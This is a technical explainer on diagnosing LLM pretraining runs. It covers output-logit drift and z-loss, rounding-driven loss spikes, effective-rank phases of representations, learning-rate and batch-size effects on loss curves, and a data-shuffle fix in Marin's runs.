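Yandex's shallow model would be good for testing such cut-offs because it reproduces a real failure at lower cost. Developers could train it several times with and without the output penalty, then count how often each ratio crosses its cut-off before a loss spike and how often it does so in stable runs.

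## What do the output logits record?

Yandex's penalty on expert outputs has the same form as z-loss, the older penalty on the output logits, which are the model's scores over its vocabulary. A shift c that all the logits share doesn't affect the loss because it cancels in the softmax:

e^(zᵢ + c) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^c e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^c Σ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

The loss curve cannot show such a drift until the logits are so large that rounding errors affect the predictions.

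### The log-normalizer and z-loss

Suppose a model's vocabulary has three words, "cat", "dog" and "fish", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The normalizer Z is e² + e¹ + e⁰, or 11.1, and the log-normalizer, ln Z, is 2.41. The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the next word is "cat", the loss is ln Z minus the logit of "cat", or 0.41 nats. Adding ten to every logit raises ln Z to 12.41 but leaves the loss at 0.41.

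Z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ (ln Z)²

With the usual λ of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.0006 for the original logits and 0.015 after the shift. These values are small, but the prediction loss does not counteract the penalty when all logits shift together. The gradient of the prediction loss is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token's logit and pᵢ for each of the others, which sums to zero over the vocabulary. The gradient of the penalty is 2λ pᵢ ln Z, which sums to 2λ ln Z, so the penalty always moves the log-normalizer towards zero.

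When ln Z reaches zero, each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so the mean is below zero. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that z-loss does not centre the logits. If a model spread its probability evenly over their vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, z-loss would be zero when every logit was −10.8. A moderately negative mean is therefore normal in a run with z-loss.

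### What to log

Different changes to the three logits affect different statistics:

| Logits | Mean | Maximum | ln Z | Entropy of the prediction | Loss on "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Ten added to each | 11 | 12 | 12.41 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Each doubled | 2 | 4 | 4.14 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| "Fish" falls to −100 | −32.3 | 2 | 2.31 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The entropy stays the same when all the logits shift together, but falls when they spread apart and the model becomes more confident. Of these statistics, only the mean shows how far the logit for "fish" has fallen. Z-loss doesn't prevent that fall because, like Yandex's penalty, it barely restrains large negative values.

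The maximum logit and the log-normalizer, ln Z, largely duplicate each other once the drift is large. With V tokens, ln Z exceeds the maximum logit by between 0 and ln V, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,304.

Some kernels, like Motif's, never hold all the output logits at once, but developers can still log the mean logit with little computation. Each logit is the dot product of a vocabulary token's row in the output matrix, eᵢ, and the final vector, h. The mean logit is therefore μ · h, where μ is the average of all the rows. The software can compute μ once per reading and then needs only one dot product for each token in the text.

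The norm of the output matrix is also easy to record, but the size of the logits depends on the learned gains of the final normalization layer too, because they scale h. If every row of the matrix doubles in length while the gains fall to 40% of their old values, the logits shrink by a fifth.

### How the drift starts

The gradient for row i of the output matrix is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. In the example, the factors multiplying h are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. They add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the rows unchanged.

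Adam breaks this balance because it rescales each gradient entry separately. In the extreme case, where it divides each entry by its current size, the row for "cat" moves one step in the direction that raises its logit and the other two rows each move an equal step in the opposite direction, so the mean logit falls. With 50,000 tokens, one row would move up and 49,999 would move down. Real updates are less lopsided because Adam's scaling reflects many steps and depends on how often each token occurs, but even a slight imbalance can accumulate.

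Google's PaLM project reported diverging output logits in 2022 and introduced z-loss as a remedy. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in small models with QK-Norm, which ruled out growing attention logits as the cause. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training, whereas growing attention logits had made runs diverge early. Without weight decay, the instability appeared at every model size they tested. Z-loss removed it, and so did weight decay in the larger models. Stollenwerk and colleagues report that Chameleon, a 2024 model for text and images, was also trained with z-loss.

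### When rounding makes the drift harmful

Suppose all three logits rise by 1,024, to 1,026, 1,025 and 1,024. Bfloat16 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so all three round to 1,024. Each word now has a probability of one third, and the loss on "cat" rises from 0.41 to 1.10. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, but this cannot restore the differences that rounding removed.

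Smaller drifts also do some damage. If the logits have a mean of −200 and a standard deviation of 2, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1 apart, so rounding can move a logit by 0.5. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that the damage depends on the size of the mean relative to the spread. They found that the rounding error, as a share of the spread, rose with this ratio across learning rates.

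In a failure called a time-bomb spike, a run looks healthy for most of training, and then its loss rises and never recovers. One experiment tested whether rounding was responsible by training models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varying only the precision of the output layer. A run counted as failed if its loss was at least 0.01 above its best so far at three consecutive evaluations in the second half of training.

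| Precision of the output layer | Failures at learning rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0 of 5 |
| 32-bit weights, 16-bit computation | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit weights and computation | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those runs failed, so growth without low precision was not enough to cause the failure.

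A second intervention supports this. After each update, the researchers subtracted the average row μ from every row of the output matrix, a method called μ-centering that Stollenwerk and colleagues had proposed. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, the subtraction changes neither the predictions nor the gradients. Yet it prevented the failure in all five runs, which is hard to explain unless rounding was involved. Z-loss also prevented the failure, as did training the output layer using gradient descent with momentum, which preserves the zero sum, instead of AdamW.

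Chen and colleagues also measured the rounding error directly. At each logging step, they recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same final vectors and took the root-mean-square difference from the 16-bit logits. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so it could serve as an early warning. But it doesn't always lead to failure. When they corrected a separate rounding error in calculating the loss, the runs with 32-bit weights and 16-bit computation got through all 16 billion tokens even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. With 16-bit weights, the correction only delayed the failure.

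All these models were small, and most of the failures came at learning rates far above normal. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to large models.

### Spikes from a few extreme predictions

Output logits can also spread apart suddenly. In a 162-million-parameter model without learned gains in its normalization layers, Chen and colleagues looked for the worst prediction at the peak of a brief loss spike. The model had to complete "Commandery" after "Command", but it gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on this prediction was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 and the standard deviation of the logits from 122 to 7, a normal value for the model.

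Masking 0.2% of the tokens removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches with a high loss only postponed the next spike, so the cause was probably in the weights or the optimizer's state, not in unusual text. The mean logit also swung sharply during the spikes, but not in a matched run with another seed that had no spikes. With learned gains, all five matched runs trained smoothly.

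### Marin's creeping loss

The best documented case from a large run is Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. The team initially left out z-loss because training was stable at a learning rate of 0.001 and they wanted to keep the setup simple.

The team started Raccoon, the side run with the slowly rising loss described at the beginning, to fix the model's poor response to fine-tuning after the first long decay. Unlike the losses of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the model's training loss did not drop at each new pass through the fine-tuning data. The team suspected that the decay had stopped too early, since its final learning rate of 0.00017 was closer to OLMo 2's peak rate than to OLMo 2's final rate. It therefore used Raccoon to lower the rate to 0.000017 over about 100 billion tokens.

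The two remedies that failed were resetting the optimizer's state, in case something in it had gone wrong, and removing weight decay, in case the gradients had become too weak to counteract it. Removing weight decay could have made the problem worse if the weights were already growing. Fine-tuning results did improve, so the rising loss did not reflect a general decline.

A second side run, Spoonbill, stopped lowering the learning rate at 0.00003, where Raccoon's loss had still been falling. The team also added small amounts of instruction data. The loss crept up again, and the team then repeated the run while tracking norms, which showed that the output matrix was growing. Adding a z-loss with the usual λ of 0.0001 stopped the rise in loss.

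The team then used the same penalty in the final decay of the main run, which lowered the learning rate to 0.000017 over 1.34 trillion tokens. The loss was still falling steadily at the end, so the team kept training at that rate for somewhat longer.

This is good evidence that the scale of the output logits contributed to the rising loss, but it doesn't establish how. The matrix could have grown because its rows drifted in the same direction, which would do harm only through rounding, or because they spread apart, which changes the predictions directly. Z-loss can restrain both kinds of growth, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. The team computed the final softmax in 32 bits, but that wouldn't restore differences lost in an earlier 16-bit step.

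Marin's rise in loss partly resembles the time-bomb spikes. Its model had seen about 600 tokens per parameter when Raccoon started, close to the 570 in the small models that failed. But those failures became more common at higher learning rates, while Marin's loss rose at very low ones. Nobody has explained why the matrix grew then.

A saved checkpoint from Raccoon could help settle the question. Someone could subtract the average row from the output matrix and measure the loss again on the same text, at the same precision. In exact arithmetic the loss would not change, so a clear drop would mean that a shared drift had been causing rounding errors.

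### Why a growing matrix can be healthy

Marin later compared two 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 42 billion tokens, one with z-loss and one without. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concluded that z-loss "seems not harmful", and the team made it the default.

In models trained from scratch, z-loss unexpectedly raised the norm of the output matrix and lowered the gains of the final normalization layer. The team attributes this to each gain affecting the logits of every token in the vocabulary, while an entry in the output matrix affects only one token's. Developers also usually exempt these gains from weight decay, which leaves z-loss as the only pressure to shrink them.

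An alarm on the norm of the output matrix would therefore be misleading. In the Spoonbill run, a growing norm accompanied a fault, but in a run that uses z-loss from the start to prevent that fault, the z-loss itself can raise the norm. The two cases could be distinguished by the mean and spread of the logits, which already include the effect of the gains.

### Is z-loss still standard?

Z-loss remains common, and Stollenwerk and colleagues list OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 among the models that use it. Other developers have chosen different limits. Baichuan 2 penalizes the square of the largest logit, and Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, which replaces each logit z with

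c · tanh(z ÷ c)

With the default c of 30, no logit can go beyond ±30.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared these approaches in models with 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each method, they measured how far the final loss was above the best loss and averaged this excess over the seven rates. In the largest model, the average was 0.41 nats with no remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with soft-capping and 0.06 with μ-centering. Z-loss sometimes failed at the highest rates. Small differences between the better methods mean little, because divergence is partly random.

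Each remedy also flattens a curve that developers might watch. Soft-capping limits the maximum logit, z-loss holds the log-normalizer near zero, and μ-centering sets the mean logit to zero. With μ-centering, the length of the output embedding matrix's average row, measured before each subtraction, is a better record of the drift than the mean logit.

Research papers report more about the output logits than the Marin team recorded in its original run. Stollenwerk and colleagues measured the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the logits on test data, and the length of the average row. Chen and colleagues tracked the mean and norm of the logits during training, and the rounding error. Neither paper proposes an alarm threshold.

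Marin has come to view z-loss more favourably. According to Chen and colleagues, its latest recipe, from August 2026, still includes z-loss, and removing the penalty made results substantially worse in tests that dropped one feature at a time. The recipe also uses an optimizer that keeps weight norms fixed, so the benefit may differ in a run with AdamW.

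## Do anisotropy and effective dimension mark stages of learning?

A language model computes its output logits from each token's final vector. If these vectors tend to point in similar directions, the representation is anisotropic. If they have 4,096 coordinates but vary mostly along 50 directions, the representation's effective dimension is much lower than its width. One study finds that effective dimension falls, rises and falls again during pretraining, while another finds that it only falls. The first pattern could reveal stages of learning that don't show in the loss curve.

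### Five ways to measure the spread

Average cosine similarity compares the directions of n vectors, two at a time:

c = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs

It is near 0 if the directions are random and 1 if they are all the same.

Effective rank and participation ratio use the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues give the variance along perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the variance shares pᵢ, and then

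effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ²

With variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is exp(0.94), or 2.6, and the participation ratio is 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.9. The participation ratio is lower because squaring gives more weight to the largest share. The gap can be much wider:

| Variance shares | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
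| One of 0.7, three of 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| One of 0.5, a thousand of 0.0005 | 63 | 4 |

Spectral decay describes how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. If the i-th strongest direction's share of the variance is proportional to i^(−α), then α is the decay rate. At α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. With 1,000 directions, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the participation ratio from 34 to 2.5.

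Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move from one vector to its neighbours, even if the vectors lie on a curved surface. A common estimator, TwoNN, divides the distance from each vector to its second-nearest neighbour, r₂, by the distance to its nearest, r₁. In d dimensions, the probability that this ratio exceeds m is

P(r₂ ÷ r₁ > m) = m^(−d)

The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions. Curvature can make this measure differ widely from the others. For example, if all the vectors lie on a closed curve with the coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 50t, their effective rank is 100 but their intrinsic dimension is 1.

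### What subtracting the mean changes

Suppose a set of vectors has a variance of 1 in each of four directions, around a mean of length √6 that points along the first. If the software subtracts the mean, the four shares are equal and the effective rank is 4. If it doesn't, the squared length of the mean adds 6 to the first value. The values become 7, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the same shares as the earlier example and an effective rank of 2.6. The average cosine is about 0.6 before subtraction and about 0 afterward.

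A growing mean can thus look like a collapse even though the vectors differ from one another as much as before. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove every distortion, since an outlier coordinate that varies between tokens can still dominate the variance. Intrinsic dimension doesn't change when the mean shifts, because it depends only on the distances between vectors, which stay the same when every vector moves by the same amount.

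### Expansion and contraction

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) was an early report of stages. It measured the intrinsic dimension of Wikipedia text in checkpoints of six models with 560 million to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the layers, intrinsic dimension rose sharply at first and then declined. Anisotropy, defined as the largest share of variance along any one direction after centring, also grew before levelling off. A model can therefore become more anisotropic while its intrinsic dimension rises, so one measure cannot substitute for the other.

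Li and colleagues also found an initial collapse, using checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo 2, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web text sequences of up to 512 tokens, took the last layer's vector for the last token of each sequence, and calculated the effective rank and spectral decay of these vectors. They named the phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking".

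| Phase | Effective rank | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls quickly | Produced repetitive text that ignored the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Matched the statistics of short phrases more and more closely |
| Contraction | Falls again | Improved sharply on factual questions |

The researchers measured how closely a model follows phrase statistics by comparing it with a lookup model. For each token, the lookup model finds the longest preceding phrase that occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. In 72% of cases that phrase was at most four tokens long. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers to trivia questions peaked late in the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on those questions began to rise steeply at about the same time. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice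 science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction.

A correlation between accuracy and effective rank can easily mislead. Across checkpoints of the five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, SciQ accuracy had a correlation of between −0.64 and −0.89 with effective rank, but accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising. Any two quantities that change steadily over most of a run will correlate, so these correlations add little to the observation that effective rank falls for much of training while the model keeps improving.

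Li and colleagues tested this more directly by removing directions from the representation. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B, SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about the level of guessing among four options. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. Five other models gave similar results. The directions with the most variance contribute most to effective rank, but the model could answer these questions without them.

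### A possible cause

To see why the phases might occur, the researchers studied a small linear model with a softmax output, trained by gradient descent. In this model, each singular value of the representation grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the gap between strong and weak directions can widen. The vectors for frequent classes separate first. The representation then expands as predictions for those classes become more confident. When the rare classes begin to separate, few dimensions are left, so the model encodes them largely in the directions that already dominate, and effective rank falls.

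The contraction disappeared if all classes were equally frequent, if the vectors had nearly as many dimensions as there were classes, or if squared error replaced the usual loss. The first two exceptions don't apply to language models, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the vectors. The toy model makes the explanation plausible, but it has only a handful of classes and no attention, and its theory assumes that learning one example doesn't affect the others.

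The model's equations also contain no learning-rate schedule, yet it still goes through an early phase in which the frequent classes separate. This is some reason to think the collapse in language models is more than an effect of warm-up.

Two later experiments support parts of the sequence in other runs. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), effective rank rose early in language pretraining and later fell, with the timing and size of the changes varying by layer. Training on formal logic beforehand made effective rank much lower in the middle and later parts of the run, so its level depends on the data as well as the stage of training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained models on numerical time series. A randomly initialized model went through a collapse and then an expansion, while one that had already learned language seemed to skip the collapse. The collapse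 may therefore reflect the move away from random weights and have little to do with language.

### A fall without an expansion

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured effective rank during training rather than on saved checkpoints, at regular intervals, using the last layer's vectors for all the tokens in a batch after subtracting their mean. Under ordinary next-token training, effective rank fell quickly and settled at a low value, with no later expansion. The average cosine similarity rose throughout.

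They regard this as a defect. The loss mainly constrains a final vector along the directions that affect the scores of a few likely tokens, so the vector can drift in other directions. To correct this, they add a second loss that trains each final vector to predict the next token's vector at an early layer, such as layer 5 of 24. Models trained this way kept a higher effective rank and a lower average cosine.

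| Mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters | Ordinary training | With the second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, nats | 2.006 | 2.006 |
| Average score on 25 tests of sentence vectors | 39.2 | 41.6 |

Two models with the same validation loss can therefore have different representations, which a developer could not detect from the loss curve. A 9-billion-parameter model also gained 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with about 2% more training computation.

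Here, higher effective rank accompanied better results, whereas in Li and colleagues' checkpoints, results improved as rank fell. The findings are compatible because one compares finished models trained with different objectives and the other compares stages of the same run. Neither shows that the change in rank caused the better results. The second loss also trains the final vectors to encode the content of the next token, which could have improved the scores even if effective rank had stayed the same.

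### Many directions, few dimensions

A different disagreement concerns how large the dimension is. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, measured feed-forward activations after decomposing them into a set of recurring directions. These are their values for Pythia-410M near the beginning and end of the period they studied:

| Layer | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) |
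|---|---|---|
| First | 142 → 128 | 52 → 45 |
| Middle | 261 → 204 | 76 → 68 |
| Last | 4.4 → 2.2 | 16 → 12 |

The researchers conclude that the activations occupy a low-dimensional structure while their variance is spread over many directions. That describes the first and middle layers well, but the pattern is reversed in the last layer, where a single direction holds at least 70% of the variance, so effective rank is close to 2, while neighbouring activations still vary along about a dozen dimensions. The last layer of SmolLM2-360M, another small open model, showed the same reversal by the end of training, with an effective rank of 1.9 and an intrinsic dimension of 15.

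These results don't contradict the three phases. The Pythia readings start at step 10,000, or about 20 billion tokens, after warm-up and probably after any initial collapse. We would expect the decline from then on during a contraction.

### Why the curves might differ

It is harder to explain why Li and colleagues found an expansion and Zhang and colleagues did not. The choice of layer cannot be the reason, because both groups measured the last layer and Li and colleagues also found the phases in intermediate layers. The layer does matter when comparing levels, as the Pythia table shows. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the representation falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output. It also reports that the layer with the lowest entropy did not have the best sentence vectors, which is another reason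 not to equate compression with quality.

Centring is a possible but unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the mean, while Li and colleagues' formula assumes the vectors are already centred. If those vectors still had a nonzero mean, its growth and decline could produce a false collapse and recovery. But shifting the mean cannot change intrinsic dimension, which Razzhigaev and colleagues also saw rise and fall.

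The choice of tokens is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues kept only the last token of each sequence, while Zhang and colleagues used all the tokens in a batch, and a few unusual tokens can distort the result. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded the first few tokens of each document and any others with extremely long vectors before calculating the participation ratio.

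If massive activations grew during training, effective rank could fall even while the vectors of ordinary tokens spread out. Zhang and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. If one token's vector were 100 times as long as each of the others, its squared length would be 10,000 times as large as each of theirs. That is more than the other 8,191 squared lengths combined, so one token could account for over half the variance. This may not have happened in Zhang and colleagues' models, because massive activations often shrink before the last layer.

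Sample size is a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues obtained the same pattern with different numbers of sequences, sequence lengths and datasets, and a whole training batch contains far more than 15,000 tokens. The remaining possibility is that the models differed in architecture, data, tokenizer and schedule. Measuring one set of checkpoints both ways, with and without the longest vectors, could help narrow down the cause.

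### Why small models may run out of room

A narrow final vector limits what a model can predict. If the vector has 512 coordinates and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 logits can vary in at most 512 independent ways. If the vectors then contract onto fewer directions, the logits vary in even fewer ways. This could contribute to late saturation, in which a small model stops improving or gets worse while larger models keep learning from the same data.

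The evidence on small models is mixed. Effective rank in the last layer of Pythia-410M fell from 4.4 to 1.8 by about step 50,000 and hardly recovered. This may be a less severe bottleneck than it looks, because Li and colleagues' removal test suggests that the weak directions may still carry most of what the model needs. They also found the three phases in Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so contraction alone does not distinguish models that stall from those that do not.

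*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about model size by measuring information instead of geometry. Its larger models first gained information about the next token and then discarded information about the input, while smaller ones had difficulty with this compression. If that is right, a small model's problem may be that it keeps too much irrelevant detail, which a low effective rank would not reveal. A test of saturation would have to record held-out loss and the whole spectrum together, and show that the spectrum changes first.

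### Following the dimension during a run

Li and colleagues estimate that the measurement needs about 10,000 samples. With too few, the result is biased downwards. For n independent vectors with a roughly normal distribution,

1 ÷ measured participation ratio ≈ 1 ÷ true participation ratio + 1 ÷ n

If the true effective dimension fell from 4,000 to 2,000, the estimate would fall from 800 to 667 with 1,000 vectors, and from 2,857 to 1,667 with 10,000. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents count as fewer than 10,000 independent samples. Using the same text and sample size each time at least keeps the bias similar between measurements.

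Most of the computation for these measurements goes to running the model on the text. Fifteen thousand sequences of 512 tokens contain 7.7 million tokens, and processing them without a weight update takes about a third as much computation as training on them. In a run with 4 million tokens per step, one measurement therefore takes about two thirds as much computation as a training step. Measuring every 1,000 steps uses less than 0.1% of the run's total computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this extra processing by measuring on the training batch, but then a change in the data can move the curve.

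Computing the spectrum of a 4,000 by 4,000 covariance matrix takes a few seconds on one chip. The participation ratio doesn't require the eigenvalues, because it equals the square of the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. This makes it easier to log often than the spectrum, but it is less sensitive to changes in the many weak directions that seem to matter for the model's answers.

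The collapse in Li and colleagues' runs coincided with learning-rate warm-up, which makes measurements from the first few thousand steps harder to interpret. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no correlation between the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension and the length of warm-up, which ranged from 375 million tokens in the BLOOM models to 4 billion in TinyLlama. But they compared only six models, which also differed in width, data and tokenizer, so they could easily have missed an effect.

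A developer watching the curve during training would also find it hard to tell which phase the model was in, because a fall could be the initial collapse, the later contraction or a fault. Li and colleagues also suggest that OLMo 2 7B may have begun further rounds of expansion and contraction late in training. They identified the phases by looking back over whole runs. To show that the measure can predict an ability, someone would have to name the ability and the step at which they expect it to appear before the model reaches that step.

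A normal range for these measures would help detect faults in training. Song and colleagues found that in the deeper layers of eight finished models, with vectors of 1,536 to 5,120 coordinates, the participation ratio within a document was typically about 117. The models lay close together on a chart of this ratio and a measure of how far apart different documents were, while networks with random weights drifted away from that region. But a network with random weights is a poor substitute for a training run that goes wrong, so the range is still unproven as a way to detect faults.

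## Which lasting shifts come from the schedule, the data order or the arithmetic?

Learning-rate warm-up may account for part of the early collapse in effective rank. The schedule's effect is clearer late in a run, when the loss drops sharply as the learning rate decays, even if the network acquires no new mechanism.

### Why loss falls when the learning rate decays

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Each position in the valley represents a setting of the weights, and its height represents the loss. Because each batch gives a noisy gradient, the weights bounce between the hillsides while drifting slowly downstream, where the loss is lower. A high learning rate speeds up the drift but makes the bounces larger. When the rate decays, the bounces shrink and the weights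 settle near the river, so the loss falls.

A simple calculation shows how the rate matters. Suppose the loss in one steep direction is ½hx², where x is the distance from the river and h the curvature. With learning rate η and gradient noise of variance σ², plain gradient descent makes the update

x ← x − η(hx + noise)

If ηh is small, the variance of x settles near ησ²/(2h), so the average extra loss is

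½h × ησ² ÷ (2h) = ησ² ÷ 4

The extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the learning rate. If it is 0.2 nats at the peak rate, cutting the rate to a tenth eventually removes 0.18 nats.

Wen and colleagues tested the picture by blending the weights of two checkpoints in different proportions. Between checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, the loss dipped and rose again, as it would on a line across a valley. Between checkpoints from the decay phase, it fell steadily. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Their tests of schedules used models with at most 1.2 billion parameters.

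The decay may also affect some tokens more than others. A toy model that predicts each token from the one before learned the predictable tokens while the learning rate was constant, and the decay then improved its predictions of the uncertain ones. If large models behave similarly, domain losses could fall by different amounts during decay even if the data stays the same.

### Predicting the drop

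Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give a formula for the whole loss curve:

L(t) = L₀ + A · S(t)^(−α) − D(t)

Here S(t) is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, so 1,000 steps at 0.0003 count as much as 10,000 at 0.00003. D(t) is the additional reduction from lowering the rate:

D(t) = B Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × [1 − (1 + C ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ(t))^(−β)]

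The sum runs over every step k after warm-up, and Sₖ(t) is the total of the learning rates from step k onwards. Each cut in the rate lowers the loss in proportion to the size of the cut, but only gradually, as the bracketed term rises from near 0 towards 1. The remaining letters are constants fitted to data.

A cut in the learning rate can lower the loss so gradually that a developer who checks only recent changes to the settings could overlook the cause. In one experiment, the researchers held the learning rate at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cut it to 0.00009 at once. They compared the loss with that of a constant-rate run at the same sum of learning rates over steps. The loss after the cut was lower, and the gap grew to about 0.09 over thousands of steps.

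Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three training runs, then used it to predict the loss under new schedules, including runs three times as long. The mean absolute error was between 0.004 and 0.005 for models with 25 to 400 million parameters. Predictions this close could serve as a baseline for detecting other changes. Luo and colleagues also proved a similar formula for a quadratic loss, where B is the expected sum of σ²/4 over all directions, which agrees with the calculation above.

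The formula assumes new data at every step and a fixed warm-up, and the tests used a constant batch size. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the formula to the effective learning rate of one group of weights, which can differ from the rate in the schedule.

### Larger batches

A batch of B independent sequences has 1/B of the gradient variance of a single sequence, so the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to η/B. Increasing the batch size should therefore lower the loss somewhat, even at a constant learning rate. Developers have a reason to increase it during a run, because *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the batch size that needs the least data to reach a target loss increases as that target falls. The loss curve in *Step 3.5 Flash* marks the three batch-size increases StepFun made early in its run.

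Other curves move as well. Quadrupling the batch halves the jitter in the training loss. It can also lower the gradient norm, whose square is roughly

|g|² + V ÷ B

where g is the true gradient and V the total variance of a single sequence's gradient. If |g|² is 0.01 and V/B is 0.15, the norm is 0.4. With a batch four times as large, it falls to 0.22 although the network is the same. The loss also falls faster per step because each step covers more text, so a plot against tokens gives a fairer comparison.

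Small changes in batch size have little effect. Marin reduced the batch of its 32-billion-parameter run from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences at step 18,500, when it had three groups of chips instead of four, and restored it at step 21,010. By the calculation above, the smaller batch would have increased the jitter by about 3%.

The effect of a batch-size change on the loss is harder to predict than that of a learning-rate cut. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes eleven runs that continued from one checkpoint with the same data order and batch size but decayed the learning rate at different speeds. At the same learning-rate sum, faster decay gave a lower validation loss. This fits the idea that the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) matters, but the batch size never changed, and the runs with faster decay needed more text to reach the same sum. According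 to *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), current theory cannot fully explain loss curves under different batch-size schedules.

### Changing which tokens count

A loss curve can also shift because the software starts averaging the loss over different tokens. StepFun put a short description before each training document, giving its type, language, domain and source. For about 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the descriptions and the documents. The developers then masked the descriptions from the loss, so they stayed in the input but the model was no longer trained to predict them. They hypothesized that the model had already learned to use the descriptions, and they wanted training to concentrate on the documents.

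Suppose a document has 20 description tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats and 980 text tokens with an average loss of 2. The overall average is 1.97 nats. Masking the description raises it to 2.00 if the software divides by the 980 remaining tokens, but lowers it to 1.96 if it still divides by 1,000. Either way, the curve jumps before the model has changed. Logging the loss on the text tokens separately, before and after the change, would avoid this artificial jump.

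Changes in scoring can affect validation loss too, as can a quirk of the test text, such as Marin's trailing spaces.

### Marin's weak shuffle

The order of the training data caused a more puzzling shift in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. In the final phase, the team began decaying the learning rate at step 160,000 and planned to finish at step 192,000. Near step 190,000, training loss jumped and did not come back down, while validation loss didn't move. This pattern usually follows a change in the data mixture, but the team had not changed the mixture, and its software kept each dataset's share of the batch constant.

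The team already suspected the shuffle within each dataset. To avoid storing a huge table of positions, the software calculated which item to read at position x:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

N is the number of items. Because a shares no factor with N, the software reads every item exactly once, but the items may still be poorly mixed. With N = 1,000, a = 7 and b = 0, the software reads items 0, 7, 14 and so on, moving from the start of the dataset to the end in the first 143 reads. If the last 100 items come from one website, 14 consecutive reads come from that site.

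The team replaced this formula with a Feistel permutation, which splits the binary form of x into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds:

(left, right) → (right, left ⊕ F(right, key))

The symbol ⊕ denotes bitwise XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ, and F is a scrambling function with a new key in each round. Every round is reversible, so each item still appears exactly once, but neighbouring items end up far apart.

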